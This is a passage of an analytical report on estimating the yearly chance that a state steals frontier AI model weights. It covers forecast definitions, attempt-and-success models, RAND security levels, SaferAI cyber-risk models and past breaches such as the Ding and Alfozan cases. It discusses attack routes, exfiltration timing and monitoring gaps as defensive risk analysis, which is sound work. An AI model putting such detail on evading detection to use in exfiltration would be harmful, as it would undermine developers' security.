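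Forecasting sites need outcomes they can check. In May 2022 Metaculus opened *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), a question on whether a leak or hack would make the weights of Meta's OPT-175B public before 2023. The 57 forecasters put the probability at 1 percent, and the question resolved as no. Because it covered only public release, a secret theft by a foreign intelligence service would not have changed the result.

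Mantic's question requires public attribution. An investigation by a major news outlet can meet this requirement if it includes several independent sources, technical details and on-the-record statements. An explicit denial by the victim counts heavily against a yes resolution. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting how good the journalists will be and how candid the company will be. Such questions are useful for testing forecasters, but a developer choosing its defences needs the probability of any theft, including one it may never learn about.

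Secrecy can also delay the discovery of a theft. Under Mantic's rules, an older theft can count if somebody attributes it between 2025 and 2030. An annual probability should instead count a theft in the year the thief finishes copying the weights. Otherwise a theft in 2026 that investigators uncover in 2029 would look like a failure of the 2029 defences.

### Converting between periods

People often give probabilities for several years at once, such as "before 2030". To compare them, the estimator converts each to a single year. If the chance of theft is p in every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. That must equal 1 − P, where P is the chance of at least one theft over the whole period, so:

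annual p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Dividing P by the number of years gives too low an answer. For example, a 60 percent chance over five years is 16.7 percent a year, but division gives 12 percent. The two methods give nearly the same answer when P is small. The formula also works for periods shorter than a year, so the Metaculus forecast of 1 percent over about eight months converts to roughly 1.5 percent a year.

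### What SL5 might mean in odds

RAND's definition of SL5 does not include a probability or a period, but Greenblatt gave both in the LessWrong discussion. He argued that a developer whose AI speeds up research tenfold would need "state proof security (SL5)", by which he meant that even a top-priority Chinese effort would "likely (80-90%) fail to steal the weights in 2 years".

The chance of theft over the two years is then 10 to 20 percent, which converts to a yearly chance of 5.1 percent (1 − √0.9) to 10.6 percent (1 − √0.8). These estimates hold only in a year when such an effort is under way.

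An unconditional estimate also depends on the chance that China is making that effort. If that chance were 30 percent, an invented figure, the product would be 1.5 to 3.2 percent a year. This leaves out years in which a state tries only a cheaper operation. If the chance of theft in those years were 2 percent, also invented, they would add 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 percentage points, for a total of 2.9 to 4.6 percent.

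All of these figures apply only with SL5 defences. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, so 1.5 to 3.2 percent is not an estimate of the present risk at either company. RAND's scores for the feasibility of each attack method also need careful interpretation, because they are for a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences. RAND counts an attack as successful even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights.

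The commenter jbash, who said he had worked in formal security, thought Greenblatt's figures were far too optimistic. He first took "top 3 priority" to mean a priority of the entire Chinese state, on a par with its own survival and above taking Taiwan. He wrote that no measures, RAND's or any others, would give 80 percent protection for two years against an effort of that priority. He doubted RAND's measures would work even if the theft were a top priority only for the spy agencies, and said RAND had left out many standard spying techniques.

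Greenblatt replied that he meant "among the top 3 most prioritized cyber attacks of that year", which is RAND's OC5. jbash accepted that this was a somewhat weaker attacker than he had assumed, but still didn't think it reasonable to expect to protect a file for two years while it was in use. He gave no number for this weaker attacker, but if he meant that theft within two years was more likely than not, the chance would be above 29 percent a year, about three times Greenblatt's upper figure.

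Neither man offered data, and RAND's own experts disagreed just as widely about OC5. Clarifying the attacker resolved part of the two men's disagreement, but they still disagreed about how well defences work. jbash also predicted that companies would refuse the isolation and supply-chain controls that SL5 requires. In his experience, organisations that rejected such measures usually adopted a poor substitute and pretended it was equivalent. An estimate conditional on SL5 is therefore useful only if somebody has checked that the company meets it.

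### When the risk is not constant

The conversion formula spreads the risk evenly across years, but the risk from a large intelligence operation changes as the operation progresses. RAND's OC5 attackers may spend years on one target. An operation might begin in January 2027, spend 18 months recruiting an insider and getting into a supplier, and then have a 20 percent chance of taking the weights in the second half of 2028. The formula gives 10.6 percent for each year, but the true figures are zero for 2027 and 20 percent for 2028. A company that saw no theft in 2027 might conclude that its defences were working when the risk was about to rise.

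The risk can also change as the attacker or the defences change. Greenblatt expected that soon after reaching SL5, developers might have to resist an effort of unprecedented size, so his two-year odds can't simply be extended to ten years. Where the estimator has reason to expect such changes, it is better to estimate each year separately and use the formula only to compare forecasts given as a single figure.

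### A definition that a developer could adopt

A developer could put these choices into three sentences, with the year and the list of models filled in:

> We estimate the chance that a state steals the weights of at least one model on our published list between 1 January and 31 December 2027. A state here means a foreign government's intelligence or military service, or a group acting for one. Theft means copying enough of a model's weights, from any system that we or our partners control, to run it at close to its original performance. We count a theft in the year the copying is completed, whether or not anyone discovers it. We exclude distillation, theft of research methods and use of a model that remains on our systems. The estimate assumes the defences we expect to have in place in 2027 and includes the possibility that no state tries.

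## Build the estimate from attempts and chances of success

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft, so an estimator can't count past cases but can build the probability from two parts. The attempt rate, r, is the number of serious operations a developer should expect in a year. The success probability, s, is the chance that the attacker obtains usable weights from one such operation.

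Analysts already break down ordinary hacking risk in much the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as the most mature attempt to apply insurers' risk calculations to computer security. An analyst using FAIR estimates how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how much a loss would cost. The first two correspond roughly to r and s. The third isn't needed here because the annual probability covers only whether a theft happens.

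### From attempts to a yearly figure

If a developer knew it would face exactly n operations, each with the same independent chance s of success, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − (1 − s)^n. Since nobody knows n in advance, the simplest approach is to assume that operations arrive at random moments and average r a year, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of exactly n operations is then e^(−r) × r^n / n!, where e is about 2.718, and the chance that all n fail is (1 − s)^n. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every possible n gives the chance of a year without a theft, e^(−r) × e^(r(1 − s)), which simplifies to e^(−rs).

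With several classes of attacker, the developer escapes only if every class fails, so the chances of no theft multiply and the exponents add:

annual probability = 1 − e^−(r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + …)

In an invented example, a developer expects three OC4 operations a year, each with a 4 percent chance of success. It also expects 0.2 OC5 operations a year, or one every five years on average, each with a 30 percent chance. The expected number of successes a year is 3 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.18, so the yearly probability of at least one success is 1 − e^−0.18, or 16.5 percent.

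The OC4 operations alone would give 11.3 percent and the OC5 operations alone 5.8 percent. These add up to slightly more than 16.5 percent because both kinds of attacker might succeed in the same year. In this example, the cheaper operations create about twice as much risk as the expensive ones, though each is far less likely to succeed.

The 4 percent estimate assumes good defences. It might suit a company that fully meets SL4, but the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. If each OC4 operation had a 20 percent chance of success instead, the annual probability would be 48 percent. Three attempts a year may also be too few. RAND thought each of the top cyber-capable nations could run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If five nations run 100 each, three is 0.6 percent of the total, which is a small share for a company whose product a state badly wants.

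The estimator also has to use the same definition of an operation for r and for s. If every phishing email counts as an operation, r may be in the thousands and s will be tiny. If an operation counts only once the attackers are inside the network, r is much smaller and s much larger. Either definition can give the right answer, but multiplying the number of emails by the success rate of intruders who are already inside would make theft look almost certain.

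### Which inputs matter most

Doubling r has the same effect as doubling s for the same class of attacker, because the formula uses only their product. But the estimator is more unsure about one than the other. The table below changes one input at a time in the invented example. The ranges are also invented, but they are about as wide as an estimator's actual uncertainty might be.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Annual probability |
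|---|---|---|---|
| OC4 operations a year | 3 | 1 to 10 | 9.5% to 36.9% |
| Success of one OC4 operation | 4% | 1% to 20% | 8.6% to 48.3% |
| OC5 operations a year | 0.2 | 0.05 to 1 | 12.6% to 34.3% |
| Success of one OC5 operation | 30% | 10% to 80% | 13.1% to 24.4% |

The success rate of OC4 operations matters most in this estimate and is also the input a developer is best placed to measure. Measuring it with simulated attacks would narrow the widest range in the table.

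The estimate depends least on the chance that an OC5 operation succeeds. Even if every one succeeded, the annual probability would rise only to 27.4 percent, because these operations are so rare. Greenblatt and jbash disagreed about this chance when they argued over whether SL5 defences could hold, but in this example it matters less than whether a state mounts a top-priority operation at all. The order would change if a company stopped nearly all OC4 operations and a rival government made stealing its models a national priority, since almost all the remaining risk would then come from OC5 operations.

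Setting all four inputs to their low values gives 1.5 percent, and setting them all high gives 94 percent. All four are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the range is too wide to justify the decimal in 16.5 percent.

### How stages and routes combine

Estimators usually split an operation into stages because a single guess at s hides too much detail. To steal weights over a network, attackers have to get inside, reach the weights and copy them out before anyone stops them. Engineers have long analyzed accidents the same way. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system by breaking the failure into smaller events and giving each a probability.

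The probability for each stage must be conditional on success in the earlier stages. Suppose half of all OC4 operations get inside the company, 40 percent of those reach the weights, and 20 percent of those that reach the weights get a full copy out. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 percent, the figure in the example above.

A common mistake is to multiply an average attacker's chances at each stage, which underestimates the overall chance of success when some attackers are better than others at every stage. Suppose half of the operations come from strong teams, which have an 80 percent chance of passing each of three stages, and half from weak teams, which have a 20 percent chance. The average at each stage is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5 percent (0.5^3). But the strong teams succeed 51.2 percent of the time (0.8^3) and the weak teams 0.8 percent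 (0.2^3), so the true average is 26 percent. The first figure is less than half of the second because most teams that pass the first stage are strong, and are therefore likely to pass the other two.

Assuming that the stages are independent can also make theft look too likely. If breaking in tends to set off an alarm, the later stages are harder than they would be for someone who had entered undetected. More often, though, the assumption makes theft look too unlikely, because skill, money and inside knowledge help an attacker at every stage.

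Layers of defence raise the same problem. RAND's SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and SL5 for eight. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 6.3 percent with four layers and 0.4 percent with eight. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared weakness, such as one administrator's account, opens every layer at once, those figures rise to 10.9 and 5.4 percent. Doubling the number of layers then only halves the risk, and adding more would not bring it below 5 percent.

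Jackson and colleagues note that some FAIR-style models treat their inputs as independent or only weakly related. For this purpose, they prefer Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones that lead to it. However, these networks require experts to supply many more numbers, and large ones are hard to compute.

A state might also have several routes to the weights, such as hacking the network, recruiting an insider or going through a supplier. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by SaferAI, separates cases in which an attacker can try every available method from cases in which it has to pick one. The same distinction applies to whole routes. Suppose an OC4 operation has a 4 percent chance of success through the network, 3 percent through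 an insider and 2 percent through a supplier. If it can try all three and their outcomes are independent, its chance is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 8.7 percent. If it can pursue only one and knows which is best, its chance is 4 percent.

The distinction changes how much a defender gains from fixing one route. If better network security cuts the first route's chance of success from 4 to 1 percent, the overall chance for an attacker who can try every route drops from 8.7 to 5.9 percent. An attacker who has to choose one route switches to the insider, so the chance drops only from 4 to 3 percent. It is also easy to leave out a route. If the earlier example had considered only hacking, adding the insider and supplier routes would raise the annual probability from 16.5 to 27.5 percent.

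### When attempts depend on the same flaw

Attempts can depend on one another, just as stages can. Ten independent operations, each with a 4 percent chance of success, give a 33.5 percent chance (1 − 0.96^10) that at least one succeeds. If the 4 percent is instead the chance that the developer's systems contain one hidden flaw that every competent attacker would find, then all ten operations succeed or all ten fail, and the annual probability stays at 4 percent however many attackers try.

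The true figure is probably somewhere in between. If there is a 2 percent chance of a flaw that anyone could use, and each operation otherwise has its own chance of about 2 percent, one operation has about a 4 percent chance of success, and ten have about a 20 percent chance of at least one success. The exponential formula assumes independence, so it usually gives a figure near the top of the range. That figure could still be too low if attackers learn enough from each failure.

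Being unsure about s creates the same problem as suspecting a hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the defences are excellent, so that each OC4 operation succeeds 1 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance that they are poor, so that each succeeds 31 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 4 percent. But with the OC5 operations unchanged, averaging the annual probability over the two cases gives 14.0 percent rather than 16.5, because successes are concentrated in the case where the defences are poor. The estimator should therefore calculate the annual probability for each possible value of s and then average the results.

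Uncertainty can also raise the estimate, because attackers may try more often when they believe the defences are weak. Suppose the developer's defences are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, it faces five OC4 operations a year, each with a 7 percent chance of success. If they are strong, it faces one a year with a 1 percent chance. The averages are again three operations and 4 percent, which would give a yearly probability of theft of 11.3 percent from OC4 alone. The correct method is to average the yearly probabilities for the two cases, which gives 15.3 percent.

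These different pictures of dependence also change what a developer can learn from failed attacks. After ten failures, a developer that believed in the single hidden flaw could conclude that the flaw doesn't exist and that an eleventh attempt of the same kind would fail too. A developer that believed in independent attempts would still give the eleventh a 4 percent chance of success. In practice, a developer may not know about all ten failures. It also can't count a quiet year as ten failures, because it can't tell an undetected theft from no attempt.

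### RAND's feasibility scores

The 2024 report from RAND contains figures that look ready-made for s. It scores all 38 methods of getting at weights from 1 to 5 for each of the five classes of operation, and each score stands for a 20-point band of probability, from "up to 20 percent" for a 1 to "more than 80 percent" for a 5. The scores are a rough centre of the opinions RAND collected from its experts. Four of the methods show how differently the classes compare:

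| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | 1 (up to 20%) | 3 (40–60%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 2 (20–40%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 2 (20–40%) | 2 (20–40%) | 4 (60–80%) |
| Bribing someone or winning their cooperation | 4 (60–80%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) |

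OC5 operations score 5 on 20 of the 38 methods, OC4 operations on nine and OC3 operations on two. The row on isolated networks matters for SL5, which relies on isolation. RAND's experts thought an ordinary state operation would usually fail to reach such a network and a top-priority one would usually succeed. The gap is much smaller for bribery. Criminals may be nearly as good at it as states, which a developer that worries only about foreign hackers could miss.

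RAND defined these scores in ways that rule out entering them in the formula. Bribery, for example, has a score of 4 for OC4. An estimator who set s at 70 percent, the middle of that band, and assumed three operations a year would get an annual probability of 88 percent from bribery alone.

The scores assume a victim with roughly SL1 defences, and no frontier developer should be that weak. The only exception is for methods aimed at a particular defence, such as breaking into protected hardware, where RAND's experts assumed the defence was there. Partial progress also counts as success if it leads closer to the weights, so a foothold on a random device with no useful permissions doesn't count. Each score is for one operation by the most capable actor in its class, so it doesn't measure how many will try, and it overstates what a typical member could do.

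The scores also overlap with each other and with the attempt rate. Each score already accounts for the chance that the attacker can carry out any other attacks the method depends on, so multiplying the scores for two consecutive steps may count the same obstacle twice. Each score also accounts for the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the cost and risk, so an estimator who had already lowered r because states are wary of being caught would count that caution twice.

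Even with better definitions, the bands would be too wide for a well-defended company. The lowest covers everything from zero to 20 percent, so an s of 0.1 percent and an s of 20 percent would both get a score of 1. With three OC4 operations a year, the first gives an annual probability of 0.3 percent and the second gives 45 percent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's general method, mentions the remedy of using bands that span orders of magnitude. For the same three operations, a band from 1 to 10 percent would give an annual probability between 3 and 26 percent, which is still a wide range but one a developer could use.

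Most of these problems suggest that the true s for a frontier developer is lower than the scores. But RAND also gives reasons to think the scores might understate the threat. Its list of methods can't include those that states have kept secret. Attackers are good at combining methods, which separate scores for each method can't fully capture. And a state that has already paid to develop a tool can reuse it cheaply, so estimates based on the full cost of an attack overstate how constrained states are.

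The table is more useful as a checklist. An estimator can go through its 38 methods to see which ones a particular developer's defences would block and which belong to routes the estimate has left out. The experts' views were fairly close on conventional hacking but differed widely on physical access, suppliers and human spies, so the estimator should allow a wider range for those routes.

### SaferAI's models of cyber attack

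Murray and colleagues have carried out the whole calculation for nine kinds of cyber attack. Each of their models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attempt does. The product of the first two is r. They wanted to find out how much AI adds to the danger, so they estimated each input with and without AI help, but the structure works for any attack.

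Their model of ransomware gangs that attack small companies shows most clearly how they estimate r. They started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that roughly 200 of these were organised teams of about ten people, that 40 percent of those teams targeted companies of the right size, and that 40 percent of the teams still in the count both stole and encrypted data. About 29 percent of these got in through a software flaw, which left about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

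Murray and colleagues estimated that a ten-person gang could handle about 150 attacks a year, while an estimate based on past attacks was about 350. They settled on 200 per gang, with a range of 75 to 500, so the ten gangs together make about 2,000 attempts a year. None of these steps needed secret information, and a reader who doubts one of the fractions can replace it and see what changes.

To estimate s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, the modelers divided attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting initial access or moving data out. They left out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. For each remaining tactic, they asked experts how likely success was, given success at the previous stage, which avoids the mistake of multiplying separate averages. If attackers had to complete some preparation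 before an attack could begin, the modelers sometimes set its chance of success at 100 percent and lowered the number of attempts to compensate. For the most capable states, the models use only broad tactics because the methods are often unknown and finer detail would be speculation.

Nine human experts gave estimates for the ransomware model. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. Each real or simulated expert gave a best guess and a range for each input. Murray and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values to produce a spread of possible results. Because all the values in one draw came from the same expert, a pessimist's high numbers stayed together and the spread reflected the experts'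 differences of opinion.

The simulation also accounts for lopsided ranges. If the best guess is ten gangs but the number could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the average is well above ten, so multiplying only the best guesses would underestimate the expected number of attacks.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the estimated harm. Only the ransomware model had estimates from both human and simulated experts, and the humans expected a far larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The humans also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while a count has no upper limit.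 Still, their disagreement suggests that experts asked about weight theft would find it harder to agree on r than on s.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the model closest to weight theft shows why. It covers a top-priority state operation to steal missile and aircraft designs from a large defence contractor. The estimated harm fell when the attackers had AI, because small decreases in several inputs multiplied into a large one. That is hard to believe, since the attackers could choose not to use AI. The simulated experts had argued that the AI tools of the time would get in the way. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same.

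### Adapting the method to weight theft

The contractor model would be a sensible place to start, because its attacker is already in RAND's OC5 class and aims to copy secret files. The estimator would have to add OC4 operations, which the contractor model leaves out and which made up most of the risk in the invented example. The estimator would also replace harm in dollars with a yes or no on whether the thief gets a usable copy. That makes the last stage stricter, because half of a weights file is generally not worth having, unlike half of a set of missile designs.

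The model would also need more routes. Each of the nine follows a single kind of attack, and MITRE's tactics mostly describe hacking. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service already has access and skips most of the stages, so the insider route needs a separate chain: the service finds someone suitable, that person agrees, and they get a copy past the company's controls. A route through technicians at the cloud providers would need its own chain too.

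Repeated attempts require a harder change. In SaferAI's ransomware model, gangs attack many different companies, so a flaw at one has little effect on the total. Several states trying to steal from the same developer all face the same defences, and a hidden flaw there could let every one of them in. The estimator would have to include that possibility explicitly, perhaps by first drawing whether such a flaw exists in each run of the simulation and then drawing the result of each operation.

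*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* models the final stage, in which the attacker copies the weights out. It assumes that the defender has a fixed chance, p, of noticing the theft on any given day, and that the theft fails if the defender notices before the copying ends. A copy that takes T days then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 2 percent, a ten-day transfer succeeds 82 percent of the time and a 90-day transfer succeeds 16 percent of the time, so slowing the outgoing connection can greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success.

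The fixed daily chance of detection also assumes independence, here between days. If there is a 10 percent chance that the monitoring doesn't cover the route the thief uses, a longer transfer is no more likely to be detected in those cases, and the success rate for a 90-day transfer rises from 16 to 25 percent. Both rates apply to an attacker who has already reached the weights, so they can supply only the last factor in s.

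People would still have to estimate most of the other factors. Murray and colleagues found little public data on how often each step of an attack succeeds against a given kind of defender, and attackers rarely publish their failures. A developer could fill some of the gaps for s by running its own simulated attacks. For r, the developer knows only about the attempts it has noticed, while an intelligence agency might know which foreign services have been told to target AI companies. The two would probably have to share what they know to produce a good estimate.

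## Check the estimate against past breaches

An estimate built from the number of theft attempts and their chance of success relies on inputs that nobody has measured well, so it needs checking against what has happened to AI developers and similar targets. AI developers have a short history, which limits this check. Older targets such as spy agencies and aircraft makers have suffered many known losses, but they are less like AI companies.

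### No confirmed theft, but two leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, and none appears to have been reported in the year since. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of copying abilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). But the alleged method was distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights.

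The weights of two well-known models have leaked. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of the company's older models in compressed form.

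Neither leak counts as state-level theft, but both began with outsiders the company had allowed to use a copy, which is a reason to include partners' machines in an estimate. The public learned of both leaks within days only because the leakers published the weights. A spy would have kept quiet, so these cases don't show how quickly a developer would notice a secret theft.

### Intrusions and insiders at AI developers

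In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024 and reported that the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A count based on public reports would therefore have missed this breach for more than a year.

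A vaguer report may describe a worse breach. Edouard and Jeremie Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, officials and data-centre operators told them of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The company is unnamed, and "intellectual property" could mean weights, chip designs or something much less sensitive. Nobody has confirmed that weights were stolen, but an estimator who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state took weights in that attack can count it as a tenth of a theft.

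The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, more than 1,000 of them according to the later of his two indictments. The charges concerned the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains large models, not the models' weights. While Ding was in China promoting his own start-up, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office. According to the original indictment, Google found the uploads at the end of December 2023, 19 months after the first one.

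A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

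Chhabria's ruling covered what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that later in 2023 he applied to a Chinese government-backed programme for recruiting technology talent. An estimator doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and can reasonably leave some probability that a state stood to gain, but the case adds nothing to the count of stolen weights. It is also weak evidence about how easily weights could be taken, because the confidential material prosecutors presented at trial, about 2,000 pages, takes up too little space to trigger a limit on outgoing traffic designed to catch terabytes.

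In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, for allegedly hiding a recording device in a company conference room. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, and the complaint doesn't accuse him of spying. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. They left open whether he wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. He was free on bond by late November, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to Combs (2026), *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

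OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or copied out weights, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). A hidden microphone would be better suited to stealing research ideas than weights. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes a separate case, in which prosecutors accuse three engineers of taking trade secrets from Google and other firms and moving confidential data to places including Iran.

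These cases are better evidence about attempts than about successes. Employees of AI companies sometimes take secrets, so the estimated rate of insider attempts shouldn't be close to zero. But nobody has shown that any of these people took weights, or that a government directed them.

### Older thefts from comparable targets

A reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to give a starting frequency, can help check the estimate. No single class closely matches a frontier developer. Large technology companies have similar networks and staff, intelligence agencies face the same top-level attackers, and defence contractors hold large design files that rival states want to copy.

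| Case | What the thief took | How long it went unnoticed | Resemblance to weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 (hackers in China) | Intellectual property, reportedly including source code for its password system | Up to about six months | Similar company and attacker, but much smaller files |
| Microsoft, 2023 (hackers in China) | A signing key, then emails of senior US officials | About a month for the emails, unknown for the key | A closely guarded secret, but a tiny one |
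| Microsoft, 2023–24 (Russian intelligence) | Executives' emails, later some source code | About seven weeks | Similar company, but less protected data |
| NSA, around 2013 (thief unknown) | Hacking tools | The public learned of it in 2016 | Ready for use by whoever has a copy |
| CIA, 2016 (an employee) | Hacking tools and documents | Almost 11 months | Similar in size and ready for use, but the thief leaked it |
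| Boeing and other aircraft makers, 2008–14 (Chinese military hackers) | Data on the C-17, F-22 and F-35 | The scheme ran for over five years | A state copying a rival's designs, which are useless without factories |
| US Navy contractor, 2018 (hackers in China) | 614 gigabytes on undersea warfare | Not public | A large transfer from a less protected partner |

The theft of Microsoft's signing key is the most instructive of the technology cases. The hackers used the key to forge credentials for email accounts, and the US State Department noticed odd activity in its mailboxes and alerted Microsoft. A federal review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The theft was discovered because the hackers used the key on Microsoft's systems. A state would run stolen weights on its own machines, so using them wouldn't expose the theft in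 the same way.

Breaches at the CIA and NSA show that large amounts of data can leave even isolated networks. The CIA kept its hacking tools on such a network, but its internal review found that users shared administrator passwords and that there were no effective controls on removable drives. The review estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took home about 50 terabytes over some 20 years before the FBI arrested him in 2016, although nobody has shown that he passed any of it on.

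A yearly rate calculated from such cases depends mostly on which companies and breaches the estimator counts. Russian hackers also viewed some of Microsoft's source code in 2020, so Google and Microsoft together had at least four known state intrusions of this kind between 2009 and 2024. Over 32 company-years, that is 12.5 percent a year. But these two companies were chosen partly because their breaches are famous. If the class had ten large technology firms and six known cases, both invented figures, the rate would be 6 in 160, or 3.8 percent. The rate would also fall if the estimator left out cases where the hackers took mostly emails, and rise if some thefts from these companies are still secret. A starting figure anywhere from 4 to 12 percent seems defensible.

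### What zero known thefts can support

Suppose five developers have each held models worth stealing for three years, and nobody knows of a theft. That makes 15 developer-years, a number chosen for illustration. If the annual probability for each developer is p and the years are independent, the chance of 15 developer-years without a theft is (1 − p)^15. Statisticians often set an upper limit at the value of p that would make such a clean record a one-in-twenty event:

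(1 − p)^15 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18.1 percent

This 95 percent upper limit means that if p were 18.1 percent, a record this clean would turn up only 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true figure is lower. The limit applies to one developer. The matching limit for at least one theft among all five in a year is 1 − 0.819^5, or 63 percent.

The best guess for the annual probability is below the upper limit, but it should be above the zero we get by dividing zero thefts by 15 years. Two formulas give such an estimate by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. Laplace's adds one year with a theft and one without, so the estimate is 1/17, or 5.9 percent. Jeffreys's adds half a year of each, which gives 0.5/16, or 3.1 percent.

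Both formulas would give 50 percent if there were no data. Laplace's formula treats every value of p from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely at the outset, while Jeffreys' gives more weight to values near the two ends, so years without a theft pull the Jeffreys estimate towards zero faster. With no real thefts to count, the numerator in each formula is just the imaginary theft it adds, and Laplace's is twice as large. The gap between 5.9 and 3.1 percent therefore comes entirely from the starting assumption. Counting the Gladstone report as a tenth of a theft would raise Laplace's figure only to 6.5 percent.

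The reference classes offer a better starting point than an assumed 50 percent chance. An estimator who infers a rate of 10 percent a year from them, and trusts it about as much as ten developer-years of direct experience, can start with one theft in ten developer-years. Adding the 15 developer-years with no known theft gives 1/25, or 4 percent.

### The chance that a theft becomes known

These figures all assume that every theft becomes known. If only a share d of thefts become known, the record limits d × p rather than p, and the upper limit on p becomes 18.1 percent divided by d. Adjusting the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates takes a little more work, because it requires applying the same starting assumptions to p and then allowing for the thefts that stay hidden.

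| Share of thefts that become known | 95 percent upper limit | Laplace's assumption | Jeffreys's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 36.2% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 60.3% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

If fewer than 18 percent of thefts become known, 15 developer-years without a publicly known theft set no upper limit on the yearly probability. That record would not be surprising enough to rule out every developer losing its weights every year.

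Nobody knows the true share, but there are reasons to think it is low. Nevo and colleagues warn that counts of detected operations understate the most advanced attacks, since the attackers best able to steal weights are also the best at hiding. Suppose criminals and states each carry out ten thefts, and eight of the criminals' thefts become known but only two of the states'. States would then account for a fifth of the known thefts, although they committed half of all the thefts. The CIA's review of its own loss similarly concluded that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead of publishing them, the agency might still not know they had been stolen.

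On the other hand, using a stolen model might expose the theft. Miqu carried a watermark, and enthusiasts had noticed its likeness to Mistral's models before the company confirmed the leak. If a Chinese company suddenly offered the public a model that answered like Claude and was just as capable, Anthropic's engineers would investigate, but they might well conclude that the company had distilled Claude, which would produce many of the same habits. A state that used the weights only to find software flaws or plan hacking operations wouldn't need to show the model to anyone.

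The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and four years later the Soviet Union tested a close copy. The test showed that the Soviets had a bomb, but investigators traced the leak to Fuchs through old Soviet cables that American codebreakers had decrypted. A state's sudden progress in AI might likewise be obvious while its source remained unclear for years.

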